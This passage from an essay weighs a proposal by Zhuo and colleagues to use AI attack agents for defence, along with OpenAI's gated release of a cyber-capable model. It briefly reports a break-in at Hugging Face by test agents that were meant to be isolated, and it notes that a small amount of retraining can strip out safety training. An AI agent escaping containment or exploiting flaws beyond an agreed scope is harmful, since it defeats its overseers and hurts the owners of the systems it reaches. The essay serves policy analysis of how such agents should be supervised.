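The paper answers several objections. Criminals have made money from unreliable tools before, so unreliability may not keep them from using AI agents. Progress in AI may stall, but planning on that would be risky. The paper also acknowledges that keeping such agents in responsible hands would be a significant challenge.

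That concession deserves more weight than the paper gives it. The plan depends on isolation, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test whose agents were supposed to be isolated. The paper appeared in February, before these incidents. It also argues that access controls fail in the long run because restricted models leak or other people copy them. If so, the attacking agents could also leak or be copied, which would give criminals a tool that defenders had refined.

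The defensive agents carry a similar risk. According to the paper, a small amount of retraining can undo a model's safety training. An agent that can repair a flaw may need little retraining to exploit it.

A critic could also say the plan puts effort in the wrong place. Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them, and the dentist may never install the patch. Safer languages and tools would protect such people without anyone having to find each flaw first. Zhuo and colleagues do not address this, since they discuss defences from the AI side rather than the design of ordinary software.

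Even so, the first half of their argument is hard to dispute. Criminals will use these agents whether or not defenders do, and old software will remain in use for decades. The sensible conclusion, which is narrower than their title, is that a few well-supervised teams should run attacking agents in test ranges that outsiders have tried to break out of, and should release findings only as fast as people can fix the flaws.

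### Who counts as a defender?

Developers already make such decisions when they release models. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its highest category of cyber risk. According to the company's announcement, the public version refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

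In this system, a defender is in effect someone the developer has approved. The model may fully answer an approved security company's request to test a hospital's network for flaws, but refuse the same request from a stranger. This is reasonable, because the wording of a request doesn't show whether the hospital agreed to the test. But it favours large organisations over the independent researchers whom safe harbours are meant to protect, and it lets a private company decide who may use the best tools to defend themselves. In Computer Weekly, the security company Rapid7 makes a related complaint that British law's broad ban on unauthorised access was never designed for automated testing at this scale.

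Approval is also a poor guide to what people do afterwards. In early 2023 Goldberg managed incident response at a respected company and Martino negotiated for victims, so both would probably have passed a check on their employers. A developer that grants access to an attacking model should therefore ask for what a careful client would: written permission from whoever owns the target, a scope that the software enforces, and a log that somebody else reads.
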